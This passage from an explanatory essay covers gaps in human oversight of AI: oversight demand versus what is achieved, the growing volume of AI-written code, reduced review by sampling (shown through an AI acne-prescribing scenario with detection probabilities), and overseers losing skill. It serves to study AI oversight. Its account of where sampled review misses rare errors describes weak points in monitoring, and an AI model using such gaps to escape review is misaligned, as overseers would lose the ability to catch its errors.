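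In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) offer a way to describe such failures. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs, and

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is how much oversight people could achieve with the knowledge, staff and tools they have. They may achieve less because they are careless or want to save money. Anthropic had the capacity to find the first three incidents in about a day, but didn't use that capacity for three months.

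Chan and colleagues apply the idea to AI that does AI research. Such AI can reduce the oversight gap by freeing researchers to review its work and by leaving more detailed records than a person would. It can also increase the gap, because it produces more work, its results may be harder to understand, and a company may employ fewer people who know the code well. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision.

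The volume of work alone could greatly increase the demand for oversight. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. If a day's code from one engineer used to take 30 minutes to read, and AI lets that engineer produce ten times as much, reading it all at the same speed would take five hours.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much oversight people achieve. Engineers may be using good automatic tests, and not every line needs the same attention. Chan and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including how researchers spend their time and how many defects reviewers missed at first. They expect counting missed defects, which means going back over old work, to take companies the most effort.

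### Reviewing fewer cases by design

An organisation may also reduce human review on purpose as evidence builds up. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list, and physicians check its decisions in three stages.

| Patients | What physicians do | Highest error rate still plausible if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | About 3% |
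| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | Review a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column gives the error rate at which physicians would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors. The calculation assumes that they recognise every error and that later patients resemble the first 500.

Once physicians see only a sample, they may take a long time to notice that something has changed. Let e be the share of prescriptions that are wrong, d the chance that a physician recognises a wrong one, and n the number in the weekly sample. Then

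P(physicians find an error that week) = 1 − (1 − e × d)ⁿ

Suppose that 1 prescription in 200 is wrong and physicians check 20 a week. If they recognise every error, they have about a 10% chance of finding one each week, so finding one takes about ten weeks on average. If they recognise only half, it takes about twenty. If they can't recognise the kind of errors the AI makes, checking more prescriptions won't help, even if they check every patient's.

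The schedule seems sensible for acne, since a poor choice from a short list of skin treatments will rarely do serious harm. It would be a bad way to supervise a system whose errors are rare but disastrous. If 1 case in 10,000 ended in disaster, the first 500 cases would have a 95% chance of including no disasters.

### When overseers stop practising

The capability gap can also grow because people lose skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people maintain the skills they need for oversight by doing the same work they hand over to AI. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

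The article's evidence is mostly about people trusting automation too much, which can happen without any loss of skill. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when automation failed or misled them, even though they could have checked the correct information.

A medical study gives more direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was about 22% when they worked without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop.

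If an overseer who is evenly matched with a system loses a modest 100 Elo points of skill, their win rate falls from 50% to 36%, even though the system hasn't improved. The gap can therefore keep growing after AI capability reaches a ceiling, because people's skills can keep declining.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that people regularly practice working without AI, as pilots already practice flying without autopilot. For software engineers, that would mean writing some code by hand even when an AI could write it much faster. Practice can preserve the skills people already have, but they will need some other way to check AI's work on tasks where it was always far better than they were.
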